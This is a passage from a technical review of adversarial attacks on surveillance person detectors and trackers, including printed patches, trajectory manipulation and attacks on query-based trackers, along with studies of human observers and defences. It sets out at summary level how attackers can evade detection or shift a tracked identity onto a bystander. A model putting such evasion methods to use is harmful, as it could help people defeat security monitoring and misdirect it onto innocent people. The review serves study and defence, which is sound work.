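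*Adversarial Tracking* (2026) classifies attacks by the part of the tracker they affect, such as the detector or association. It places two further attacks under association: a "blind" attack, which labels a person as background, and a "blur" attack, which gives the person a wrong label. These categories overlap, because labelling a person as background is also a missed detection. Recording the detector's output separately from the track numbers therefore helps a tester identify which part to repair.

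*PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) carries out this kind of attack with a printed patch instead of altered video. The detector draws a box around the patch as if it were a person. Long and colleagues computed the pattern so that this false box overlaps the wearer's own box and is similar in size. The tracker then has two candidates for the wearer's track, and if the false box fits its prediction better, it assigns the wearer's number to that box. The true box gets a different number or none. They also designed the pattern to lower the detector's confidence in the wearer, which makes the tracker less likely to choose the true box.

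They tested the patch digitally on ByteTrack and FairMOT and physically on foam boards, and report that it disrupted tracking in both settings. However, the false box moves with the wearer, so if it takes over the wearer's number, that number still marks the right place, and someone reviewing the footage would see one person with two boxes. This is less harmful than a Tracklet-Switch attack, which transfers the number to another person. The harm increases if the numbers keep changing or if the patch's box takes over a bystander's track.

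Long and colleagues' measures make this difference hard to see. Their "tracking attack success rate" adds the falls in IDF1 and in MOTA, an older score that subtracts missed, false and switched detections from a perfect result. The sum is then divided by twice the share of boxes under attack. This rate can exceed 100%, and reaches 150% if both scores fall by 15 points when the patch affects 10% of boxes. Another measure, for specific targets, adds false detections to identity switches, so a patch could score well by producing false detections without changing anyone's identity number. Their identity obfuscation rate counts only switches and comes closest to measuring confusion between people.

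### AdvTraj, which alters no image

AdvTraj, an attack by Wang and colleagues, works through the way the attacker moves near another person. Unlike the attacks described so far, it doesn't make the detector or the embedding err. The attacker wears ordinary clothes, and the detector can draw every box correctly.

Most trackers predict straight, steady movement, so a person who moves differently creates a gap between their predicted box and their real one. AdvTraj, Wang and colleagues' method, chooses movement that makes each person's predicted box fit the other's real box better than their own, as in the altered column of the two-person example. The Hungarian algorithm compares the total fit across all pairs, so a good fit in one crossed pair is not enough. AdvTraj has to improve the fit of both, although the attacker controls only one of the two people.

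The tracker then assigns the attacker's number to a stranger. If police had marked that number as a suspect's, the system would now follow the stranger as the suspect.

Wang and colleagues first had a computer with full knowledge of the SORT tracker steer the attacker in a driving and walking simulator, and they replayed the resulting scenes on five other trackers. They then filmed from a rooftop as members of their team walked without a computer's guidance or knowledge of the tracker. The table covers the surveillance scenes. Each filmed result has a baseline in brackets, which is the rate at which the tracker confused two people who crossed paths at random.

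| Tracker | Uses appearance | Simulated attack | Filmed, similar clothes | Filmed, different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | no | 100% | 30% (8%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| ByteTrack | no | 89% | 40% (12%) | 30% (8%) |
| OC-SORT | no | 92% | 27.5% (6%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| Deep OC-SORT | yes | 93% | 45% (14%) | 22.5% (10%) |
| BoT-SORT | yes | 74% | 6.5% (4%) | 5% (2%) |
| StrongSORT | yes | 84% | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

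Without an attack, no tracker in the simulation confused one person with another in the surveillance scenes. The attacks succeeded so often partly because the conditions favoured the attacker. The simulator supplied exact bounding boxes, the two figures looked identical, and the computer had everyone's position and could correct the attacker's path in every frame.

On every tracker, the attack succeeded less than half as often in the filmed trials as in simulation, even though Wang and colleagues defined success more loosely for the filmed trials. A simulated attack counted only if the tracker permanently exchanged the two people's numbers, while a filmed attack counted if one person's number passed to the other. Still, on four of the six trackers, the filmed attack caused confusion at least twice as often as ordinary crossings did.

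The samples are small. The filmed rates all match a whole number of successes out of 40, except BoT-SORT's 6.5%, which may be a misprint. The highest rate, 45%, would be 18 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

StrongSORT never failed in these filmed trials. Wang and colleagues credit its motion filter, which adjusts how much weight it gives each detection, and its use of smooth curves to fill short gaps in a track. But it failed 84% of the time in the simulation, so the filmed result shows only that it resists people walking unaided, not an attacker whose movements are precisely controlled. In other filmed trials, shot from a moving car with the two people dressed alike, it failed 15% of the time.

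A tracker seems to benefit from appearance only if it avoids updating its records from boxes that contain two people, so comparing appearance does not explain the ranking by itself. Deep OC-SORT compares appearance but was the most vulnerable tracker when the two people wore similar clothes. DeepSORT, which Wang and colleagues discuss separately, relies mainly on appearance and uses motion only to rule out unlikely matches. It confused people in 22.5% to 40% of ordinary crossings and 50% to 75% of attacks.

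Defences that look for strange patterns in the image cannot detect AdvTraj, because the image contains none. Wang and colleagues suggest adding depth measurements from a second camera or a laser scanner, since two people whose boxes overlap in the picture may stand metres apart. A motion model that tolerates sudden changes could also help, but they warn that tuning one to resist attacks might cause more identity errors in normal conditions.

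### Trackers without a cost matrix

Newer trackers merge detection and association in one neural network. They describe each person by a query, a vector that records the person's appearance and movement. MOTR, an early tracker of this kind, processes each frame as follows:

1. It takes the track queries from the previous frame, one for each person it is following, and adds detection queries for people who may have just appeared.
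2. It compares all the queries with the image and with each other, which helps it avoid reporting one person twice.
3. It produces a box and a confidence score from each query. A box from a track query keeps that track's number, so no separate matching step is needed.
4. It updates the queries of the people it found and passes them to the next frame.

MOTRv2 adds a separate detector to this design, and MeMOTR adds a long-term memory. Samba changes how the tracker updates its queries, and CO-MOT changes how it learns them.

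Bouzidi and colleagues developed FADE, an attack on these trackers with two versions. The first, flooding, exploits the limit on how many queries a tracker can carry forward. If a tracker has room for 30 and the scene contains 21 people, adding 15 convincing false tracks brings the total to 36, and six real people may lose their places. The second, memory corruption, alters the queries themselves without changing the number of tracks, so that each person's query no longer resembles the one from the previous frame.

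Bouzidi and colleagues knew each tracker's parameters and changed the pixels of a single frame by at most about 3% of the brightness range. The table gives HOTA on MOT17. It also includes results for ordinary adversarial noise not designed for these trackers, and for Daedalus, an older attack that makes a detector output many false boxes.

| Tracker | No attack | Ordinary adversarial noise | Daedalus | FADE, flooding | FADE, memory corruption |
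|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.6 | 49.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 57.4 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 46.8 |
| MeMOTR | 67.4 | 59.9 | 42.4 | 41.4 | 41.6 |
| Samba | 62.9 | 58.4 | 54.4 | 45.5 | 48.0 |
| CO-MOT | 58.2 | 55.9 | 40.0 | 37.3 | 41.7 |

All five trackers are vulnerable, but the evidence that FADE exploits something specific to queries is uneven. Bouzidi and colleagues write that attacks designed for older trackers are ineffective against trackers that use queries. Hijacking and F&F were ineffective against MOTRv2, leaving its HOTA at about 56, but Daedalus did as much damage as FADE to MOTR and MOTRv2 and nearly as much to MeMOTR. On MOTR, ordinary adversarial noise caused about two-thirds of the loss. FADE's specialised design made the clearest difference on Samba.

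HOTA's components show two kinds of failure. On MOTR, flooding left detection accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.4 compared with 49.9, while association accuracy fell from 70.4 to 42.2, so the tracker still found people but lost their identities. Its rate of identity switches rose only from 7.2 to 8.7, so reporting only switches would have made the attack look minor. On MOTRv2, detection accuracy also fell, from 49.2 to 31.7, so the tracker detected real people less reliably as well as mixing them up.

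One altered frame can lower the score of a whole video because its effects continue into later frames. In an example with MeMOTR, the tracker dropped everyone just after the attack and did not start new tracks until 15 frames later, although all the frames in between were clean. If a tracker finds everyone again but gives them new ID numbers halfway through a video, association accuracy can fall to 50% without any further error.

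Bouzidi and colleagues are only partly right to argue that older trackers limit such damage better because they match boxes afresh in each frame. A fresh match can recover a box, but Lin and colleagues found that swapped identities on those trackers could stay swapped until the end of the video.

Flooding was not consistently more damaging in crowded videos, even though crowds leave fewer free queries. MOTRv2 and CO-MOT each lost about 30 points to flooding on the crowded MOT20 videos, compared with 21 on MOT17. But MeMOTR lost 12 points on MOT20, compared with 26 on MOT17.

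### What FADE only simulated

Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated two attacks on the camera itself, entirely in software. In one, sound vibrates the camera's image stabiliser and blurs the picture. In the other, electromagnetic interference adds coloured stripes. They kept the effects within ranges that earlier researchers had measured on real devices, but those devices were mainly phones and dashboard cameras, and many fixed surveillance cameras may have no stabiliser to vibrate.

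In these simulations, the three-frame memory-corruption attack lowered MOTR's HOTA on MOT17 from 58.6 to 45.1 with blur and to 42.8 with stripes. MOTRv2 was more resistant, and its HOTA stayed above 53 with either.

The experiments did not include random blur or stripes as a control, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from optimising them. Optimisation may matter little for stripes. In a test on part of the MOT17 footage, five rounds lowered MOTR's HOTA from 52.0 to 43.4, and 145 more lowered it only to 41.9. Blur needed far more optimisation, with HOTA at 49.5 after five rounds and 39.9 after a hundred. Operators may have reason to worry about interference with the camera even when nobody has optimised it.

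The digital attack would also be difficult to use live. Computing the change for one frame took about three seconds on a powerful desktop graphics card, in which time a camera running at 30 frames a second records about 90 more. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest preparing the changes in advance, citing their finding that changes computed on one tracker also affect others. On trackers other than MOTR, these transferred changes lowered HOTA by 5 to 13 points, usually much less than changes computed on the tracker itself. But an attacker working in advance would need a change prepared for one scene to work on another, and transfer between trackers does not show that it will.

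### Simple filters against FADE

Bouzidi and colleagues tried three lightweight defences, which randomly change each frame's colours, blur it slightly or add noise before it reaches the tracker. The table shows HOTA on MOT17 with whichever defence worked best.

| Tracker | No attack | Flooding | Flooding, filtered | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.6 | 45.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
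| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 39.3 | 53.2 | 46.8 | 53.4 |
| MeMOTR | 67.4 | 41.4 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 57.1 |
| Samba | 62.9 | 45.5 | 56.2 | 48.0 | 51.0 |
| CO-MOT | 58.2 | 37.3 | 53.4 | 41.7 | 53.5 |

The filters brought MOTRv2 back to about 53 against either attack but barely helped MOTR. On MeMOTR, they repaired most of the damage from flooding but less of the damage from memory corruption. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest this is because false tracks depend on fine noise that filters easily disrupt, while memory corruption shifts the description of real people in ways that survive filtering. CO-MOT does not fit this explanation, because it recovered equally well from both attacks.

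For each tracker and attack, the three filters gave results within about 1.5 points of each other, and usually much closer. Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that FADE does not depend on any one feature of the image. But they give no results for filtered video without an attack, so part of the remaining loss could come from the filters. If blurring alone lowered MOTRv2's score by three points, for example, the attack would account for only about four of the seven points still lost.

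They also computed the attack without accounting for the filters. An attacker who knew that a site blurred its video could include the blurring in the computation, just as the makers of adversarial clothing include folds and changes of light. The recovery to 53 is therefore evidence only that the filter helps against an attacker who does not know about it, and an adaptive attack might well undo much of that recovery.

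## What human observers see and detectors miss

A person in an adversarial shirt is usually obvious to anyone watching the footage, even when the detector draws no box. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested patterns of irregular coloured cells. A person detector easily found figures "wearing" random patterns, but its performance broke down when an optimiser had arranged the cells, using the same colours. Loud clothing alone therefore does not explain the failure. A human viewer would probably see both versions as ordinary camouflage, so the optimised arrangement must disrupt something that the detector relies on but people do not need to recognise a person.

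### Texture or shape

One explanation is that neural networks recognise objects by their surface texture, while people use shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The researchers made 1,280 of these pictures with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 categories. Four image classifiers labelled the same pictures.

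When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. These percentages exclude the many pictures that people or networks assigned to neither category.

The bias toward texture came from the training pictures rather than the network's design. After Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, it classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. It was also more accurate under most kinds of image distortion, but less accurate under blur, which is common in footage of distant people.

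Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the experiment:

- The "textures" contained pieces of shape. An aeroplane covered in clock texture, for example, is covered in parts of clocks.
- The texture filled the background as well as the object, so more of the picture supported the texture answer.
- People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

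The first two objections are serious. The third may explain a few answers, but hardly a figure as high as 95.9%.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of making two kinds conflict. They cut photographs into a grid of squares and shuffled them. Shuffling large squares destroys the overall outline, and shuffling small ones also breaks up smaller parts. To weaken texture, they smoothed surfaces while mostly keeping the edges. Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for a fifth of a second. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. CLIP is a transformer that learned from pictures paired with text.

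| Change to the photograph | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled in a 3 × 3 grid | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| Shuffled in a 6 × 6 grid | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% | 75.8% |
| Smoothed surfaces | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% | 94.9% |
| Colour removed | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% |

The network with basic training lost far more accuracy from small squares than from smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the edges and contours of small parts. This could also explain the 2018 result, since a network that appeared to recognise clock texture may have recognised the shapes of small clock parts.

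The comparison between shape and texture is uneven. Burgert and colleagues found that a 6 × 6 shuffle removed about 82% of the shape information in a picture, while smoothing removed only about 48% of the texture. The networks might have lost considerably more accuracy if smoothing had removed as much texture as shuffling removed shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares. Modern training often cuts out parts of pictures, so the better-trained networks may have been exposed to similar damage.

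People kept nearly all their accuracy when nine large squares changed places, so they did not need the whole outline either. They differed from the basic network in coping better with damage to small parts.

Neither study tested a person detector against an attack, and people were not among the 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues also tested their networks inside Faster R-CNN, an object detector, on a standard collection of everyday objects, but without adversarial inputs. The network trained only on repainted photographs did no better than the ordinary one, with a mean average precision of 70.6% against 70.7%. A network trained on both kinds of photograph, then further on ordinary ones, reached 75.1%.

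Applying either result to a patterned shirt is therefore an inference. The shirt covers the real edges of the torso and adds many false ones, while the head and legs stay visible. A detector that adds up evidence from many small parts might lose too much of it to detect the wearer, whereas a human viewer can recognise somebody from the head alone. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' heat maps, which no longer followed the body when people wore the new texture.

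A model that uses shape more like people do is not necessarily robust, though. CLIP's results were very close to people's, but Liang and colleagues found in their tests that detectors that, like CLIP, match images to text were not reliably more robust to patches.

### Whether adversarial images influence people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, then showed them to 38 people. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, less than two frames of video at 25 frames a second, and was followed by visual noise. Participants chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. As a control, they also saw photographs with the alteration itself flipped upside down, which almost never changed a network's answer.

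People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design, the same numbers of participants and apparently the same data. It puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points.

The alteration degraded the image and also steered people towards a particular label. In another part of the experiment, neither label was correct. For example, people saw an aeroplane altered to resemble a dog and had to choose between cat and dog. They picked the label that the alteration favoured significantly more than half the time.

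Elsayed and colleagues write that the alterations generally did not change what people saw when they had unlimited time, but a small effect may remain. In a version of the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, Veerabadran and colleagues found an error rate of 13.5% with the alteration and 8.9% with the control. They acknowledge that the alteration may simply have covered useful parts of some pictures.

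Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much fainter alterations on 1,174 people in three experiments. Participants compared two nearly identical versions of a photograph, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like a named category, such as a cat. In one experiment, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different category. People chose the version that the networks favoured 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two.

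With the faintest alteration in the third experiment, people agreed with the networks' direction on 52% of trials, where chance was 50%. A network that was not used to design the alterations agreed on 85.3%. Participants also made few errors when they had to name what a single altered photograph showed.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels and asked them to guess the labels. The pictures ranged from abstract patterns to photographs with a small patch in one corner. Across eight experiments with 1,800 online participants, most people agreed with the machine more often than chance.

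They did not necessarily agree with it often. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated the average agreement.

| Pictures and choices | Participants who beat chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, two labels | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
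| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a corner patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels, a participant who chose the same label as the machine for just two of 48 pictures counted as beating chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that, by this method, 45% of blindfolded people would have counted as agreeing with the machine.

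Dujmović and colleagues also showed that how often people agree with a network's label depends on the alternatives offered. One network labelled a picture of a glowing orange curve a volcano. Volcano is a sensible guess if the alternatives are random objects, but a lighter, a missile and a table lamp can all have a similar glow. When people chose from four labels for each of ten pictures, agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar-looking ones, where chance was 25%. People were apparently making educated guesses from colour and outline.

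Of these pictures, the corner patches are the most similar to an adversarial patch on clothing. Some resembled small versions of the object the network reported, which made the network's answer easier to guess. A patch designed to hide a person usually has no target object, because it is optimized only to lower the detector's scores. A viewer may therefore find nothing to recognize in it, though there are exceptions, such as the 2019 patch that came to resemble a teddy bear.

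All these experiments measured which label or picture people chose, not whether they failed to see a person. A two-point bias in choosing which picture of an omelette looks more like a cat gives no reason to expect a guard to overlook someone in a patterned jumper. Elsayed and colleagues' participants did misidentify animals, but only after a glimpse far shorter than a guard normally gets.

It is less clear why people resist these attacks. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's feedback connections, which need time to act, may make human vision more robust. But they point out that alterations computed on networks without such connections may transfer poorly to brains that have them. An attacker can compute exactly how each pixel affects a known network, but not how it affects a human brain. The experiments therefore compare direct attacks on networks with attacks transferred from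 networks to people.

### Whether the clothing looks ordinary

A guard may see the wearer without becoming suspicious. An attacker who wants to avoid both the detector and the guard needs a pattern that passes as normal clothing. Queen Mary University of London's *Visual adversarial attacks and defenses* calls this property noticeability, the extent to which a viewer can tell that something has been altered. It lists three ways to measure it: asking people to compare altered and original images, asking them to rate the naturalness of single images alongside the originals, or using software that estimates image quality.

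Many researchers don't test whether their attacks look natural to people. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks, 20 of which claimed that their attacks looked natural or inconspicuous. Eleven of those 20 reported no experiment to support the claim, and only five had tested it on people.

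Li and colleagues ran a larger test, with simulated cars rather than clothes. Their 126 participants, recruited on a campus and averaging 22 years old, viewed each picture for 2.5 seconds and rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. The most natural-looking attack averaged 2.77, compared with 3.93 for unaltered cars. Two of the other attacks had been presented as more natural-looking than their rivals.

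Such ratings need a control, here the score for unaltered cars. Without it, a reader might compare 2.77 with a perfect 5 and blame the attack for the simulator's artificial look.

Naturalness ratings also varied with distance, angle and light, and changing these conditions raised them by up to 35%. One attack was rated less natural than another overall but more natural at 10 m. A researcher could therefore make a pattern seem inconspicuous by choosing a favourable view. Patterns looked more natural from further away, but distance also blurs them for the detector, so a garment may be least effective at the distances where it looks most ordinary. A fair test would measure naturalness and effectiveness against the detector at the same distance.

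The choice of participants can distort the result too. *IAP* (2025) describes a nearly invisible digital patch and a test with 28 people, all with a background in machine learning. They looked at pairs of images and could say that one, both or neither was adversarial. They correctly identified the new patch 4.2% of the time and an older one 94.5%. Specialists may be better than guards at spotting such patterns, which would make the low figure more impressive. But they were examining still images for digital changes, so the test is weak evidence of how a printed garment looks in a corridor.

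*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) reports how natural 32 participants found traffic signs with simulated damage. The participants were 23 to 35 years old, and 17 had a background in computer vision. They could look at the 256-by-256-pixel images for as long as they liked. The damaged signs scored close to real ones, but images this small could hide details that a passer-by would notice.

How ordinary something looks is harder to judge for clothing than for most cars and signs, because it depends more on the place. A brightly patterned shirt may go unnoticed at a festival but stand out in a bank. The heated T-shirt described earlier also looks plain until its wearer switches it on, so people shown a photograph taken beforehand would rate it as very ordinary. In a more useful test, guards would view short surveillance clips of people in adversarial, ordinary patterned and plain clothes, and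 say whom they would watch more closely. The question should not mention adversarial patterns, since people looking for a strange shirt are more likely to find one.

### The operator as a safeguard

An operator watching a scene can miss a person who is clearly visible but unexpected, a failure called inattentional blindness. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014) tested this on 84 infantry personnel and 87 civilians monitoring surveillance footage. An unexpected event appeared in the area they were watching and stayed in view, but 66% of participants did not report it in a questionnaire afterwards.

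When the event was unrelated to the monitoring task, 79% of participants missed it, compared with roughly 53% when the event was relevant. The second figure assumes the groups were about the same size. Both figures would be too high if some participants noticed the event but forgot it before they answered, which may have happened. Näsholm and colleagues also collected descriptions from participants as they watched, which better separates failing to notice from forgetting.

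Human observers also become less attentive the longer they watch. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace research on this decline to laboratory studies that Norman Mackworth began publishing in 1948, in which people detected fewer brief targets over time. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* cites evidence that even trained lifeguards become significantly less vigilant within 10 minutes.

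Most of the evidence that vigilance declines over time comes from laboratories. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts only four studies of the decline in real work, against 608 publications on the subject in a medical database. In one of the four, radar operators looking for submarines detected fewer after 30 minutes, and those looking for aircraft detected fewer after 45. Another study, of 16 radar operators, found no decline. A laboratory figure alone is therefore a poor basis for setting the length of a guard's shift.

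A falling detection rate can also have two different causes, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain. The observer may have become worse at telling targets from everything else, or may have started to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two by using the false-alarm rate as well:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[z(H)+z(F)\big].$$

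Here $H$ is the share of targets that the observer reports and $F$ the share of harmless events reported by mistake. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, is higher when the observer distinguishes targets better, and the criterion, $c$, is higher when the observer is more reluctant to report anything. Suppose two guards start a shift equally well and both find only 75% of targets an hour later:

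| | Targets found | False alarms | Sensitivity $d'$ | Criterion $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both guards at the start | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| First guard after an hour | 75% | 3% | 2.56 | 0.60 |
| Second guard after an hour | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |

One guard sees as well as before but has become more cautious about reporting, while another has become worse at telling an intruder from a shadow. A break might help the second guard, but the first may need different instructions about when to report something. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that much of the usual decline in vigilance comes from a stricter criterion for reporting.

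Automatic alerts could well encourage such a shift. People miss rare targets more often than frequent ones, according to *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, and the effect grows the longer they do the task. In Baltimore County, fewer than 1% of Omnilert's alerts required a call to the police, so someone who dismissed every alert without looking would almost always have been right.

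A careful operator can reject a false detection because the picture shows a box with nobody in it. It is harder to catch a tracker that swaps two people's identities, because each box still surrounds a real person and the operator has to remember who had which number before. When the detector misses someone, an operator who watches only alerts has nothing to check.

Let $r_d$ be the share of people whom the detector flags and $r_o$ the share of those whom the operator confirms. If $q$ is the chance that the operator notices a person without an alert, the share of people found is

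$$R=r_d\,r_o+(1-r_d)\,q .$$

Suppose adversarial clothing lowers $r_d$ to 40% and the operator confirms 95% of the people flagged. If the operator looks only at alerts, $q$ is zero and the system finds 38% of people. Confirming every alert would raise that only to 40%. If the operator also watches the live video and notices 34% of the people who trigger no alert, the system finds 58%.

The 34% matches the share of Näsholm and colleagues' participants who reported the unexpected event. Those participants were already looking where the event appeared, while a guard may have dozens of screens, so the figure may be too high for a control room. For an intruder in an empty corridor, where nothing else competes for attention, it may be too low. Observers in the studies described here had no detector, so the results don't show whether alerts make people watch the rest of the video less. That seems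 likely, because one of the main reasons to buy the software is to spare operators from watching every screen.

A person in an adversarial shirt is still plainly visible in recorded video, so an investigator who knows the time and place can find them later by watching the recording. But an investigator who searches the archive by detection or track number will not find the frames in which the detector missed that person.

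## Defences and what they cost

Since guards can't be expected to catch everyone the software misses, researchers have tried to make the software harder to fool. They can change how they train the detector, clean up the image before running the detector, or check the system's output for signs of an attack. Most results are for single images and use average precision (AP), which is 100% if the detector finds everyone and ranks any false boxes below the true ones. A high AP means little if the attacker in the test didn't know about the defence, because a real attacker may find out about it.

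### Training the detector on attacked pictures

Adversarial training shows the detector pictures that have been altered to fool it, together with the correct boxes, and updates the alterations as the detector improves. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, adapted this to patterns that people can wear. Their method looks for detector parameters $\theta$ that keep the error $L$ low even under the worst alteration:

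$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta_p,\,\delta_g} L\big(f_\theta(x+M\odot\delta_p+\delta_g),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad |\delta_p|\le\beta,\quad |\delta_g|\le\epsilon .$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the detector, $x$ a photograph and $y$ its true boxes. The patch $\delta_p$ can change a pixel by up to 25% of the brightness range ($\beta$), but only where the mask $M$ allows it. The noise $\delta_g$ covers the whole picture and is limited to 1.6% ($\epsilon$). Training repeats these steps:

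1. Choose a random square near the centre of a labelled box. Half of the boxes get one. If the square were always in the same place, the detector could learn to work out the box from the patch.
2. Divide the square into 64 cells, measure how strongly the detector's error depends on each, and keep the 32 most influential.
3. Add the patch and the noise to the photograph and run the detector.
4. Use the resulting error to adjust the detector, the patch and the noise together.

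If a person's box is 50 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, the square is about 32 pixels wide and covers a fifth of the box. The patch fills half of that square, so it is much smaller than a patterned jumper.

Li and colleagues trained the Faster R-CNN detector on a large collection of everyday photographs, then attacked it with full knowledge of its parameters. The defence is part of the detector, so this attack is already adaptive. The table shows AP on photographs of pedestrians and on rendered figures in adversarial clothes. AdvOD, an earlier method, trains with faint noise only.

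| Training | Photographs, no attack | 2019 patch | Rendered figures, no attack | Whole-garment texture (2022) | Camouflage texture (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| AdvOD | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than a percentage point and recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the adversarial textures. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for AdvOD. PBCAT shouldn't slow the detector in use, because it changes only the detector's parameters.

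Much of the improvement seems to come from the faint noise. Training with patches alone left AP at 35.4% against the 2019 patch, slightly below the undefended detector's. Adding the noise raised it to 72.8%, and choosing the most influential cells raised it to 77.6%.

The result for whole-garment texture is less certain than the others. Li and colleagues give it as 60.2% in some tables and 63.3% in others. It fell to 19.0% when they kept 70% of the cells instead of half, and to 43.7% when they kept 30%. They compared these settings on the same attacks they used to evaluate the method, so the defence could well do worse against a new texture.

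PBCAT's benefit also varied between detectors. On FCOS, a single-stage detector, it raised AP against the 2019 patch only from 53.9% to 58.0%. The improvement over AdvOD that Li and colleagues emphasise is larger, at 28 points, because AdvOD had made FCOS worse than ordinary training did. On DN-DETR, a transformer, PBCAT raised AP against the patch from 2.4% to 56.3%, but AP reached only 16.8% against the whole-garment texture.

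They didn't test YOLO, the family of detectors that most attacks in this field target. Adversarial training of a detector works best when its main image-processing network has already been adversarially trained on a large image collection, and no such network was available for YOLO. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, worked around this for YOLOv8 by substituting a different network and using AdvOD's training method. The resulting detector had an AP of 66.3% on ordinary photographs, compared with 96.0% for Faster R-CNN trained the same way. An operator with a YOLO system may therefore have to accept much lower accuracy on ordinary images or change detectors.

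Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a more robust detector makes surveillance more effective and could intrude further on privacy.

### Finding the patch and removing it

Many operators can't retrain a detector they bought from a supplier. They could instead add a program that finds a suspicious area and blacks it out, blurs it or fills it in before the detector runs. NAPGuard does this with a second detector trained to recognise adversarial patches. PAD uses a large general-purpose model to divide the picture into regions, and looks for one that doesn't fit its surroundings.

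*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest independent comparison. It tests 11 defences on 11 detectors, using 94 patches computed by 13 methods. The table gives AP for people across all the detectors and the lowest result for any pairing of detector and attack.

| Defence | How it finds a patch | Average AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
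| None | – | 30.7% | not reported |
| NutNet | Looks for areas that a model of normal pictures cannot reproduce well | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | Looks for regions that do not fit the scene | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | Uses a detector trained on patches | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | Looks for abrupt changes in brightness | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| SAC | Uses a network trained to outline patches | 60.9% | 20.6% |

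The top three defences are practically tied on average, but their running times differ enormously. PAD needs about 30 seconds per image, during which a camera at 25 frames a second records 750 more. NutNet was among the fastest defences and also had the best worst-case result. But on YOLOv7, which had resisted the attacks fairly well by itself, adding NutNet lowered the average AP from 65.1% to 63.7%.

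The defences that found patches most accurately did not always give the best protection. NAPGuard outlined patches far more accurately than any other defence, but NutNet, which was only average at this, protected the detectors slightly better. Buyers should therefore judge a defence by how many people the detector finds once it is applied, rather than by its patch-finding score.

Zheng and colleagues also photographed printed patches with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 m, in different light and from different angles. PAD did worse than many of the other defences in this test because it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them. That error could hide an intruder who wears no patch. The defences were weakest when the patch was within about 30° of facing the camera directly.

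A patch detector also depends on the examples it was trained on. NAPGuard reached an AP of 50.2% on the adversarial T-shirt, which was not in its training data. Retraining it on a more varied collection, still without that T-shirt, raised the AP to 70.9%. Suppliers would need to update such a defence much as antivirus software is updated, and would usually lag behind the people designing new patterns.

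The attacks in this main comparison targeted the detector but ignored the defence. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested NAPGuard against attackers who knew about it, and the results were very different:

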